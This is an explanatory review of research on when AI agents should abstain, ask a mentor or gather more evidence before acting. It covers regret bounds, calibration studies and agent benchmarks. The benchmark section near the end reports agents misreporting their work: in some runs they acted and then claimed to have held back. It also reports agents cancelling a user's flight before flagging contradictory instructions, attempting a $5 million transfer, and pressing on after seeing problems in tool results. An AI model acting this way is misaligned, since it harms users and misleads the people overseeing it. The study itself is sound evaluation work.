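In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that cannot ask for help but can always decline to act. It already has a policy that works well in familiar cases. In each round, it receives a new case x, a point in n-dimensional space, and either follows its policy (commits) or abstains. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing about the reward for committing. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on losses, and the agent then observes that reward with some noise. A declined case does not come back, and the next case is drawn independently from the same distribution.

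For the robot arm, x might be the difference in kilograms between a box and the standard weight that the arm was trained on. Two assumptions allow the agent to learn something about unfamiliar boxes. The expected reward r(x) for committing is positive at x = 0, the completely familiar case, and it changes gradually:

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two cases. If L is 1 and a standard box earns 1 point, the agent can be sure that lifting any box within 1 kilogram of the standard weight does no harm on average. A box 5 kilograms heavier might earn a point or lose 4.

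Regret here is the reward the agent loses by not always making the better choice. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average loss per round approaches zero.

### Why blind trials fail, and when caution fails too

Suppose r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, and the agent always commits in the first round to see what happens. Abstaining would have paid 0, so its expected regret is at least

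E[0 − (1 − L‖x‖)] = L · E‖x‖ − 1.

This is infinite if the average distance E‖x‖ is infinite, which can happen even though every distance is finite. Suppose the distance is between 1 and 2 half the time, between 2 and 4 a quarter of the time, between 4 and 8 an eighth of the time, and so on. Each of these infinitely many ranges adds at least half a unit to the average, so the average is infinite.

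The same argument applies if the agent commits in the first round with some fixed probability or first abstains for a fixed number of rounds. The argument therefore rules out the many standard algorithms that begin by trying every option once.

The regret is infinite only if losses have no limit. Consider a distribution of this kind in which the distance exceeds d with probability 1/d. If we cap the distance at a million, a blind trial with L = 1 loses only about 14 points on average. But the average is a poor guide to the danger, because in one run in a million the agent loses almost a million points.

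Caution fails if every case is too unfamiliar to test. Suppose all cases are at distance T, and committing either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives a reward of 1 − LT, with equal probability. Until the agent commits, it sees the same thing in both situations, so whether it ever commits can't depend on which situation it is in. If it never commits, it loses T points when committing is safe. If it commits even once, it loses at least LT − 1 points when committing is harmful. Its expected regret is therefore at least half the smaller of these losses, and both grow linearly with T.

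This is Heaven or Hell with an added option to stay out. The proof requires the distance to grow with the number of rounds. With cases 1,000 units away, L equal to 1 and a million rounds, the agent could risk a test, because a harmful trial would lose 999 points once and settle the question for the rest of the run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in every run, since a long enough run can make up for it. The model doesn't cover a crash that ends the run or traps the agent.

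### A region where the agent may experiment

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm restricts experiments to cases that are not too far from familiar ones:

1. It draws a ball of radius ln T around the familiar case and calls this the trusted region. The agent always abstains outside it.
2. It divides the region into cubes, or bins, with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)). Expected rewards within a bin can differ by at most L√n · w, so the agent treats all cases in a bin alike.
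3. For each bin, it keeps the average reward μ̂ from the k times the agent has committed there. It also calculates a confidence radius γ(k), which shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The bin's true average is very likely to be within γ(k) of μ̂.
4. If μ̂ + γ(k) + L√n · w is below zero, even an optimistic estimate says that committing is harmful, and the agent abstains in that bin from then on. Otherwise it commits and updates the average.

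With a million rounds, one-dimensional cases, L = 1, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the trusted region extends 13.8 units in each direction and contains almost 2,800 bins. The confidence radius after k trials in a bin is about 10.6/√k. The agent usually gives up on a bin after one trial if committing there loses 12 points, but it needs about 115 trials if committing loses 1 point. It therefore loses far more in total where the harm is harder to detect.

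This reverses the accumulator's burden of proof. The agent acts in every bin of the trusted region until the evidence shows harm, because it gets evidence only by acting. Outside the region, no amount of evidence would make the agent commit.

The algorithm needs to know L and the noise level in advance. Because of the reversal, a designer who overstates the noise to be careful makes the agent slower to stop committing in harmful bins. The higher estimate widens the confidence radius, so the agent needs more trials to conclude that a bin is harmful. If the designer doubles the noise estimate, the agent commits about four times as often in harmful bins before it stops.

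The "trusted" region also includes cases where a good result is not guaranteed. In the example, if committing yields 1 point in the familiar case, the first assumption guarantees a good result only within 1 unit of that case, yet the agent experiments up to 13.8 units away. The region's radius depends on T but not on L, so if L were 100, one trial near the edge could lose almost 1,400 points. The algorithm keeps each mistake small compared with what the agent can gain over a long run, but that may still be too large a mistake for a robot arm working near people.

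### How much the caution loses

Up to a constant factor, Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise. The first term covers the agent's experiments inside the trusted region. The second covers the opportunities it misses outside, which are worth at most 1 point each. For any fixed distribution of cases, both terms grow more slowly than T.

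The slowdown grows with the number of dimensions, n. The exponent (n+1)/(n+2) is 2/3 for n = 1 and 11/12 for n = 10. If we ignore the logarithms, halving the average loss takes the agent 8 times as many rounds in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in ten.

The logarithms make the guarantee much weaker in practice. An agent that always abstains loses at most T points. With all constant factors set to 1, the first term drops below T after about 25 million rounds for n = 1, but only after about 10^390 rounds for n = 10. The agent may do much better than its upper bound, but in ten dimensions the trusted region for a million rounds contains more than 10^16 bins. Unless the cases cluster tightly, almost every one will fall in a bin the agent has never tried, so it will commit to nearly everything inside the region and learn almost nothing it can reuse. Liaw and Plaut note that the algorithm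 could do better by using results from neighboring bins, which it ignores.

The second term measures over-caution. Suppose the cases follow a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, with a scale of 1. With a million rounds, 4.6% of cases fall outside the trusted region, and the agent declines all of them even if its policy would have handled them perfectly. With a billion rounds, the figure is still 3.1%.

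Liaw and Plaut ran simulations of up to 500,000 rounds in which each case was a single number x. Committing earned either 1 point every time or 1 − |x| points, and the cases came from either a Gaussian or a Cauchy distribution. A standard algorithm that explores without regard to distance did well in three of the four combinations but lost an enormous number of points in the fourth, where unfamiliar cases were harmful and fairly common. The cautious algorithm did well in all four. The simulations met the theorem's assumptions, so they illustrate the theory but do not test it on realistic problems. They also did not compare the algorithm with other cautious learning algorithms, because Liaw and Plaut found none that allowed a fair comparison.

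The approach depends on abstaining being harmless. A valve controller that used this algorithm would abstain whenever a leak was too unfamiliar, and gas would keep escaping.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and whose only goal is to avoid an irreparable error. Let μₜ be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. Its chance of getting through all T steps is the product

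μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T.

Theorists usually require only that the average loss per step approach zero. That is far too weak when the agent must survive every step, because its chance of doing so is the product of its chances at each step. Suppose the risk at each step of a T-step run is 1/√T, which approaches zero as T grows. With 10,000 steps, the risk per step is 1%, and the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 2 in 10^44. For that chance to approach 1, the total risk over the run has to approach zero.

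The agent never observes μₜ, because we see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer to a new case, it needs what Plaut, Zhu and Russell call local generalization, which means that if the mentor's action was safe in one case, it is nearly as safe in a similar case, and the difference in safety is at most L times the distance between the two cases.

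Even a perfect mentor is not enough under these conditions alone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the agent asks the mentor in a shrinking share of steps, in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the possible cases into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps, L = 1 and enough questions to cover a tenth of the sections. The agent has to guess in about 900,000 steps and is wrong in half of them. Each wrong guess has an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, so after 450,000 of them the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided one.

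Ruling this out requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. One such set contains every rule of the form "operate if the spot on the X-ray is larger than some size", because each answer from the mentor narrows down the size for all later cases. With this further assumption, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that both the total risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question can approach zero. Their result concerns avoiding catastrophe and leaves open whether the agent can also earn a high reward.

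### Asking when a state is far from earlier ones

Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that have to earn reward in an environment with irreversible actions, no resets and an unlimited number of states. At each step, their agent does the following:

1. It predicts the mentor's action from the answers it has received so far.
2. Among the unfamiliar states where it asked for help before, it looks for those where the mentor chose the predicted action, and finds the one nearest to the current state.
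3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, or there is none, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. With a small fixed probability it also asks the mentor, but only to improve later predictions.

Predicting well keeps the number of wrong actions small. Asking the mentor in unfamiliar states limits the harm from each wrong action, because the agent acts on its own only when the mentor has already recommended the same action in a state at most ε away. One wrong action therefore adds at most Lε of risk, and the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of wrong actions. With ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and enough random questions, this total falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)).

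An agent that ends up in a worse state than the mentor would have reached may lose up to one point of reward at every remaining step. To bound the lost reward, Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the total risk by about T. Regret relative to the mentor and the number of questions both grow at most roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T.

As with the agent that has no mentor, the guarantee weakens quickly as dimensions are added. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

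| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw and Plaut: exponent of T | 2/3 | 11/12 |
| Average loss per round after a million rounds | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Plaut and colleagues: exponent of T | 3/4 | 21/22 |
| Share of steps with a question in a million steps | 3% | 53% |
| Increase in steps needed to halve that share | 16 times | 4.2 million times |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so an agent would need a much more compact description of its situation. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could also considerably reduce the number of questions, since their agent begins with no knowledge and learns only from the mentor.

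Dangerous and safe states also have to be far apart in the description. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which normally carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would break the assumption. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it has to measure distances between states perfectly. It also has to observe the state fully, which excludes the noisy sensors that make an accumulator useful.

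### Earlier agents that deferred to an advisor

Kosoy's 2019 agent can delegate an action to an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor behaves. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis that becomes too improbable. Before acting, the agent checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the intended action. If so, it delegates, because the action might lead to a trap.

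This keeps the burden of proof on acting, because the agent acts on its own only after the evidence has ruled out every hypothesis under which the action might be unsafe. If the agent plans about H steps ahead, its regret grows roughly as H^(3/4) and its number of delegations as H^(1/4). These exponents don't increase with dimension, but the proof requires a finite number of states and hypotheses. Kosoy's agent can also outperform its advisor and approach the best possible reward, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent performs nearly as well as its mentor.

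Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define a pessimistic agent. It takes its most probable models of the world until their posterior probabilities add up to, say, 95%, and chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its posteriors. If the mentor's expected reward under that pair exceeds the agent's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.

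Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers never thought to forbid that event. For example, if nobody has ever opened two particular valves at once, the agent will probably leave it to the mentor to do so first. This result comes close to a general rule against unknown disasters, but the calculations are intractable. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 experiment in which Gaskett found that extreme pessimism, which assumes the worst possible result at every step, did more harm than good.

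### Can an agent tell when it needs help?

The proofs assume that an agent can recognize an unfamiliar state. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test, where an agent without help usually ran past it to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor.

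Help improved the results even when the agent asked rarely. But an agent that asked when it was unsure which action to take usually asked at the wall, after it had already passed the coin. An agent that asked at random moments did significantly better, and about as well as one that used a detector of unusual images. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions worked because some came early enough to prevent the mistake.

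They then trained rules for asking directly on the test levels, to see how much better an agent could do. With a rule based on the game's images, the agent asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. With a rule based only on its internal representation, the agent asked more often when the coin was absent, mainly near ledges. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because in training it could win by running right. If so, no measure of unfamiliarity based on that representation could have detected that the coin had moved.

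In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert in 19 simulated environments. They penalized each step of the expert's help, and the agents had never worked with the expert in training. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained with access to the expert and the test environments. Danesh and colleagues attribute this gap to the simple kinds of rules used in the methods, so better rules might close some of it.

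### The burden on the mentor

In the one-dimensional example, a share of 3% means about 32,000 questions in a million steps. If each takes a minute, the mentor spends over 500 hours answering them. With ten dimensions, it would be almost 9,000 hours. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor, which is why they study agents without one. The mentor could instead be another program, as when one language model passes a question to a stronger one, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as that program.

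Plaut and colleagues count regret and questions separately because it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. A designer who knows the value of the mentor's time could weigh them. If the agent loses 2 points for asking a question and 10,000 for a catastrophe, asking is worthwhile whenever it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 1 in 5,000. The agent would need to estimate that risk, which it cannot observe and which Plaut and colleagues' algorithm never calculates.

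The mentor must also be safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no available mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system at all. Having a person watch and step in when something looks wrong is not an equal substitute because, as Cohen and Hutter note, a person who would never cause a disaster may still fail to recognize the steps that lead to one.

Finally, in these models the mentor answers before the agent has to act. If an operator needs ten minutes to reach a leaking valve, the controller loses 600 points while it waits, so it still needs a rule for what to do until help arrives.

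## Language-model agents: gathering evidence before committing

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or an email account. The model reads the result of each call before choosing the next one. Some calls only gather evidence, such as by looking up a record or running a test. Others commit the agent by sending a message, deleting a file or making a payment. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 365 of the 541 tools in its test environments as only reading information or checking a condition, and the other 176 as changing something.

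Such an agent delays by making another lookup, which takes time and money. It has no accumulator or explicit threshold. Earlier results stay in the text the model reads, and at every step the model chooses whether to make another lookup or commit, as the recurrent agent in the guessing game chose between a no-op and an answer. Researchers can only find out by experiment whether the agent behaves as if it had a threshold.

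### Confidence and the decision to answer

A threshold is useful only if the model has an internal estimate of how likely it is to be right and acts on that estimate. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions. They first asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Using 1,000 other questions, they rescaled the probability the model gave its chosen option to match how often it was right. Then they asked the original questions again, adding a fifth option, to decline. The instructions recommended caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

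The fifth option reduced wrong answers from 36.3% of questions to 13.4%, but it also reduced right answers from 63.7% to 30.0%. GPT-4o lost about 1.5 right answers for each mistake it avoided, so declining was worthwhile only if the penalty for a mistake was at least about 1.5 times the reward for a right answer.

GPT-4o declined more often when its earlier confidence was low. Confidence predicted this much better than the question's difficulty or topic did, but it still left most of the variation unexplained. At a confidence of c percent, the fitted probability of declining is roughly

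1 / (1 + e^((c − 77)/20)).

At 77% confidence, the model is equally likely to answer or decline. If 77% were a strict threshold, the model would always answer at 97% confidence and always decline at 57%. But by this formula, it declines 27% of the time at 97% and answers 27% of the time at 57%.

To test whether a model's confidence causes its decision to answer or decline, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between its average activity on 25 questions where it was confident and on 25 where it was unsure. Without any change, the model declined 28.2% of new questions. Adding the difference to its activity lowered this to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised it to 66.5%. The signal that controlled declining was a poor guide to which answers were wrong, since accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%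 as the share answered rose from 33.5% to 93%.

This experiment shows that an internal signal controls whether the model declines, but it is weaker evidence that the signal is confidence in the answer. The researchers sorted the questions by how much the probability of the best answer exceeded that of declining, so the difference they added may partly represent an inclination to decline, whatever the reason.

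In a last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but followed the threshold only loosely. According to the fitted formula, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or decline when the stated threshold is 1.80c − 97.6, where c is its confidence in percent. This happens at 82% confidence when the threshold is 50%, and at 99% confidence when the threshold is 80%.

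The original wording had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it hardly ever declined. A designer who needs a particular threshold should therefore apply it in the program that runs the model rather than rely on the prompt.

### Pandora's box

The models in those experiments could not look anything up. An agent with tools also has to decide whether another check is worthwhile. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, study this decision with a version of Pandora's box, a search problem that the economist Martin Weitzman analyzed in 1979. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1 point, and the agent knows how likely each box is to contain it. The agent can either check a box, which reveals whether the prize is inside but multiplies the final reward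 by a discount factor γ, or commit to a box, which ends the game.

Let q be the posterior of the most likely box. If the agent commits to that box now, it expects q points. If it checks the box first, it expects

γ · [q + (1 − q) · V],

where V is the expected reward from playing on with the other boxes after an unsuccessful check. V cannot exceed 1, so the expression in brackets cannot exceed 1 either, and checking is worth at most γ. The agent should therefore commit whenever its posterior is at least as high as the discount factor.

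With two boxes, an unsuccessful check shows that the prize is in the other box, so V is 1 and checking is worth γ. The agent should commit if q is above γ and check if q is below it. With three or more boxes, it should sometimes commit even when q is below γ. Suppose there are three equally likely boxes and γ is 0.4. An immediate guess is worth 0.333. After an unsuccessful check, the agent's best option is to guess between the other two boxes, which is worth 0.5, so checking first is worth 0.4 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5) = 0.267. The agent should therefore guess, even though q is below γ. Ding and colleagues state the two-box rule as if it held for any number of boxes, but the algorithm in their experiments does the full calculation.

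In this game, a wrong guess only forfeits the prize. If it also loses L points, committing with two boxes is worth q − (1 − q)L, while checking first is still worth γ. The agent should then commit only if

q ≥ (γ + L) / (1 + L).

With γ = 0.9, the threshold rises from 90% when L is 0 to 99.1% when L is 10.

Even a small language model can apply the rule. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, 100 games with three boxes. Given the probabilities, it made the best choices in 94 games when it could reason step by step, but in only 20 when it had to answer without reasoning. In one game without reasoning, the probabilities were 4%, 68% and 28%, and γ was 0.2, so it should have guessed the second box immediately. Instead, it checked the first box, then the second, and then guessed the third, which could earn at most 0.04 points.

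### Where the probabilities come from

Outside such games, nobody gives the agent the probabilities. Ding and colleagues next tested the same model on questions about obscure facts, where it could answer from memory or search first. Before answering, the model stated its confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.618. It was right on only 22.6% of questions without searching, so its average stated confidence must have been around 84%. The researchers then used other questions with known answers to convert each stated confidence level into the model's usual accuracy at that level. This reduced the gap to 0.029.

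An agent with well-calibrated estimates can directly compare answering from memory with searching first. With a search, the model was right on 57.8% of questions. If searching halves the reward for a correct answer, it earns 28.9% of the full reward on average, so the agent should answer from memory only when it is more than 29% likely to be right. An agent that took its original stated confidence literally would almost never search.

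A model that reported 22.6% confidence on every question would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would give no basis for choosing which questions to look up. A low calibration error therefore does not guarantee good search decisions, which may be why the corrected probabilities raised the reward only slightly. The model earned 0.293 points per question with these probabilities in its prompt and 0.283 without them. Never searching earned 0.226 and always searching earned 0.213.

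Ding and colleagues also compared their method with plain reinforcement learning. The agent had to write code to read a data file without knowing its format, such as whether commas or semicolons separated the values. It could run a test that revealed one detail of the format, or run its code and see whether it worked. Each test and each run reduced the final reward. The file's name hinted at the format, and a small separate network learned to turn this hint into probabilities.

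An agent trained on the reward alone earned 0.259 points on average. One that also received the probabilities earned 0.268, or 3.5% more. The gain was statistically significant at only two of the four penalty settings, where the penalty for running code was no larger than the penalty for running a test. The reward-only agent learned to always run a test first, whatever the penalties, while the agent with probabilities sometimes tried its code immediately when the penalty for doing so was small.

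The estimates have to be reasonably good. The reward fell to 0.251 when the researchers replaced them with equal probabilities for every option, and to 0.203 when they gave the agent 95% confidence in wrong options.

### Agents that recognize useless results and keep searching

The tests in the file-reading task were always right, but real tools can fail without warning. For example, a search index may go out of date and return text irrelevant to the question. One useless result is only weak evidence that the source is broken, because a different query might succeed. Suppose a broken source always returns useless results and a working one does so 40% of the time. Each useless result adds log(1/0.4) = 0.92 to the log odds that the source is broken. Five in a row raise the probability from 50% to 99%.

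Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents add up evidence of this sort. The agents had eight actions to answer a question that required two facts, using a tool that searched ten paragraphs. In some runs, the researchers broke the search tool by replacing every result with an unrelated paragraph. In others, the tool worked throughout, failed one to three times and then recovered, or failed from the third result onward. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that the question could not affect what the original agent did next.

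The seven agents included four open-weight models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine. Where the researchers recorded their judgments, the agents called a broken source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one on its own, but it got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer.

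Mistaken optimism about further searching doesn't fully explain this. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favored answering.

### Separating evidence from elapsed time

It is hard to tell whether an agent stops because of the evidence. If the source is broken from the start, each step adds another useless result, so an agent that simply answers late will seem to respond to the evidence.

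Zhang and colleagues therefore compare decisions at the same step. Suppose that after four results, an agent answers 40% of the time if all four were useless, but only 10% of the time if the first was useful and the next three were not. The time-matched contrast is the first rate minus the second, here +0.30. An agent that decides when to answer only by the step number answers equally often in both cases, so its contrast is zero. The contrast is negative if the agent answers more often when it has found something useful.

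A negative contrast can be reasonable, because one useful result may be enough to answer the question. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of each further "useless" judgment separately from that of earlier useful results. For the three smallest models, the probability of answering fell by 1 or 2 percentage points with another "useless" judgment, although it should have risen.

The researchers then tried several ways of making agents stop at the right time. The table shows results for two of the models. Success is the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over all failure patterns.

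| Change to the agent | Qwen3-8B: contrast | Qwen3-8B: success | Qwen3-32B: contrast | Qwen3-32B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | 44.8% | −0.07 | 50.9% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 | 42.3% | +0.01 | 51.7% |
| Permission and a countdown of remaining actions | −0.20 | 46.4% | 0.00 | 58.1% |
| Permission and a written rule to stop after five useless results | −0.18 | 43.9% | +0.08 | 52.6% |
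| Countdown and a stated price per search | −0.19 | 45.8% | +0.09 | 57.5% |
| Program enforces the five-result rule | +0.33 | 47.4% | +0.33 | 57.2% |

The prompts affected when the agents stopped much more than why they stopped. When allowed to answer from memory, Qwen3-8B often answered before a recovering source had returned anything real. When given a countdown, the smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer. When the limit was raised from 8 actions to 16, these models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made roughly twice as many tool calls on a broken source but did not succeed more often. Even when the prompt included a running count of useless results, the three smallest models did not use it to decide when to stop.

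Step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem either. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of the questions with a broken source, but it also answered too soon when the source was about to recover. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence without help, but it still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where it had judged five results in a row useless.

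### Enforcing the stopping rule

In the last row of the table, the program that runs the agent counts how many times in a row the agent has judged a result useless. When the count reaches five, the program removes every action except the final answer. The count is an accumulator with a threshold of five, and a useful result resets it to zero.

The contrast is positive here by design, so the effect on success is more informative. The rule raised success significantly for all four open-weight models and for Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from 50.1% to 59.8%. For Claude Sonnet 5, tested on only 100 questions, the overall gain of about 2 percentage points was not statistically significant. As the table shows, a countdown worked about as well as the rule for some models, but it used many more searches when the limit was high. The program also doesn't need a good judge of usefulness, since a simple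 check for words shared between the question and the result worked about as well as the agents' own judgments.

The threshold of five suits these sources, which recovered after at most three failures. When the researchers tested sources that recovered after five, the rule made the agent give up just before they recovered and lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate by 21 percentage points. A designer would need to set the threshold using records of how long real outages last.

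The rule also forces the agent to answer, which makes sense only when a wrong answer is no worse than no answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 170 of the 284 questions it had to answer after five useless results. If each wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer gained, the model would have scored higher by declining all 284.

### Acting first and objecting afterward

The search agents lost time and right answers, but their mistakes changed nothing outside the conversation. Liu and colleagues tested agents that could do more damage, in simulated environments with tools for tasks such as booking travel, managing files and transferring money. Their benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks. In one version, the agent has everything it needs and should act. In the other, a single changed detail means the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both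 versions correctly.

Under this scoring, an agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair. An agent that ignores the details and acts with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The researchers tested 17 models:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B
- **Anthropic:** Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7
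- **Google:** Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- **Chinese developers:** DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5

On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have abstained. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired score, 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini scored 90.5% on acting and 65.4% on abstaining. Opus was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

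Scale Labs lists the newer models GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 on its leaderboards for other skills, but nobody appears to have published their scores on this benchmark. The older results do not indicate whether these models would score better or worse than their predecessors, because the trends differed between model families. Later Claude and Gemini models abstained more accurately than earlier ones, whereas later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at abstaining.

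The overall score for abstaining slightly overstates the danger, because an agent counts as abstaining only if it says that it is not going ahead. In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it avoided the harmful action but did not tell the user that anything was wrong. In 19.7%, it went ahead without objecting. In another 2.6% (115 runs), it acted and then claimed to have held back.

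In one task, the instructions for changing a flight contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the existing flight before they pointed out the contradiction, leaving the user without a seat. They could have read the instructions through and checked the alternatives first, which would have taken a few lookups. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

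The models showed no sign of using a higher threshold for actions with consequences. They refused or asked for clarification in 63.0% of the tasks that would change something and 62.0% of those that only called for a report. In 74% of the failures where the problem came to light only during the task, the agent had seen the problem in a tool's result and went ahead anyway, as happened with the broken search tool.

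### Unclear instructions and missing evidence

More lookups don't help with some tasks in the benchmark. If a user asks an agent to send a contract to "Sam" and the address book lists two people called Sam, a second search returns the same two names. The agent has to ask the user which Sam they mean, and it loses nothing by asking before it starts.

Liu and colleagues divide their tasks into eight groups by what is wrong in each one. The table gives the 17 models' average paired score for each group and what would be needed to settle a typical case.

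| What is wrong | Average paired score | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions leave out a necessary detail | 51% | An answer from the user |
| The instructions are ambiguous | 39% | An answer from the user |
| The instructions contradict each other | 33% | An answer from the user |
| The action has very high stakes | 36% | Approval from someone with authority |
| No available tool can do the job | 67% | A different tool |
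| An essential tool fails | 56% | A later attempt or another tool |
| Sources disagree | 28% | Further evidence from an independent source |
| A risk emerges during the task | 55% | Approval from someone who knows the risk |

An evidence threshold applies most directly when sources disagree, which is also where the models did worst. In one task, a file's metadata gave its version as 2024, while the official register gave 2025. For an agent that accumulates evidence, the two would roughly cancel out, so it would look for a third source or tell the user. If a tool fails, the agent should retry it a limited number of times, as the five-result rule allows.

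Two other studies from 2026 address the problem that Liu and colleagues describe. In *Designing for doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a checkpoint that can block a tool call before it runs. The checkpoint looks for an unclear instruction, an unverified fact, or missing authority to act. Depending on which it finds, the agent asks for clarification, makes a limited number of further checks, or hands the decision to someone else. This keeps the agent from searching for evidence when it needs an instruction. The researchers evaluated the design on 144 scenarios.

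*Agentic abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang) adapts existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering so that some of the tasks are impossible. Some have a request that is vague or rests on a false assumption. Others are impossible because of the environment, such as a shop that doesn't stock the item. The study measures whether agents stop and how quickly. Timing matters because an agent can recognize an unclear request immediately, but has to search for a while before it can conclude that an item is missing.

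### Passing uncertain steps to a larger model

When the instructions are clear but the model is unsure what to do, it can ask a more capable model for help. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, built an agent that normally uses a small, cheap model and passes its most uncertain steps to a large one. The agent measures uncertainty from the probabilities that the small model assigns to the words, or parts of words, in its proposed action. If there are n of them with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the uncertainty is

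−(1/n) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ).

For an action with three parts whose probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, this gives 0.30. If the result exceeds a threshold, the large model reasons about the step from scratch and chooses the action. The researchers set the threshold so the agent would call the large model about five times per task in a trial run. The threshold therefore limits spending on the large model but does not guarantee a particular error rate.

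The agent was tested on 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation where a task might be to find a mug, clean it and put it on a shelf. The small model was Qwen3-80B and the large one was GPT-5.2.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68% | $9 |
| Small model, with random steps passed on | 77% | $14 |
| Small model, with uncertain steps passed on | 81% | $16 |
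| Large model alone | 78% | about $45 |

The agent passed about 15% of its steps to the large model and did as well as the large model alone, for roughly a third of the cost. Its lead of 3 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Random calls for help produced about two thirds of the improvement, so a large part of the benefit came from consulting the large model at all, rather than from choosing when to. Trinh and colleagues likewise found that random requests for help worked well in CoinRun.

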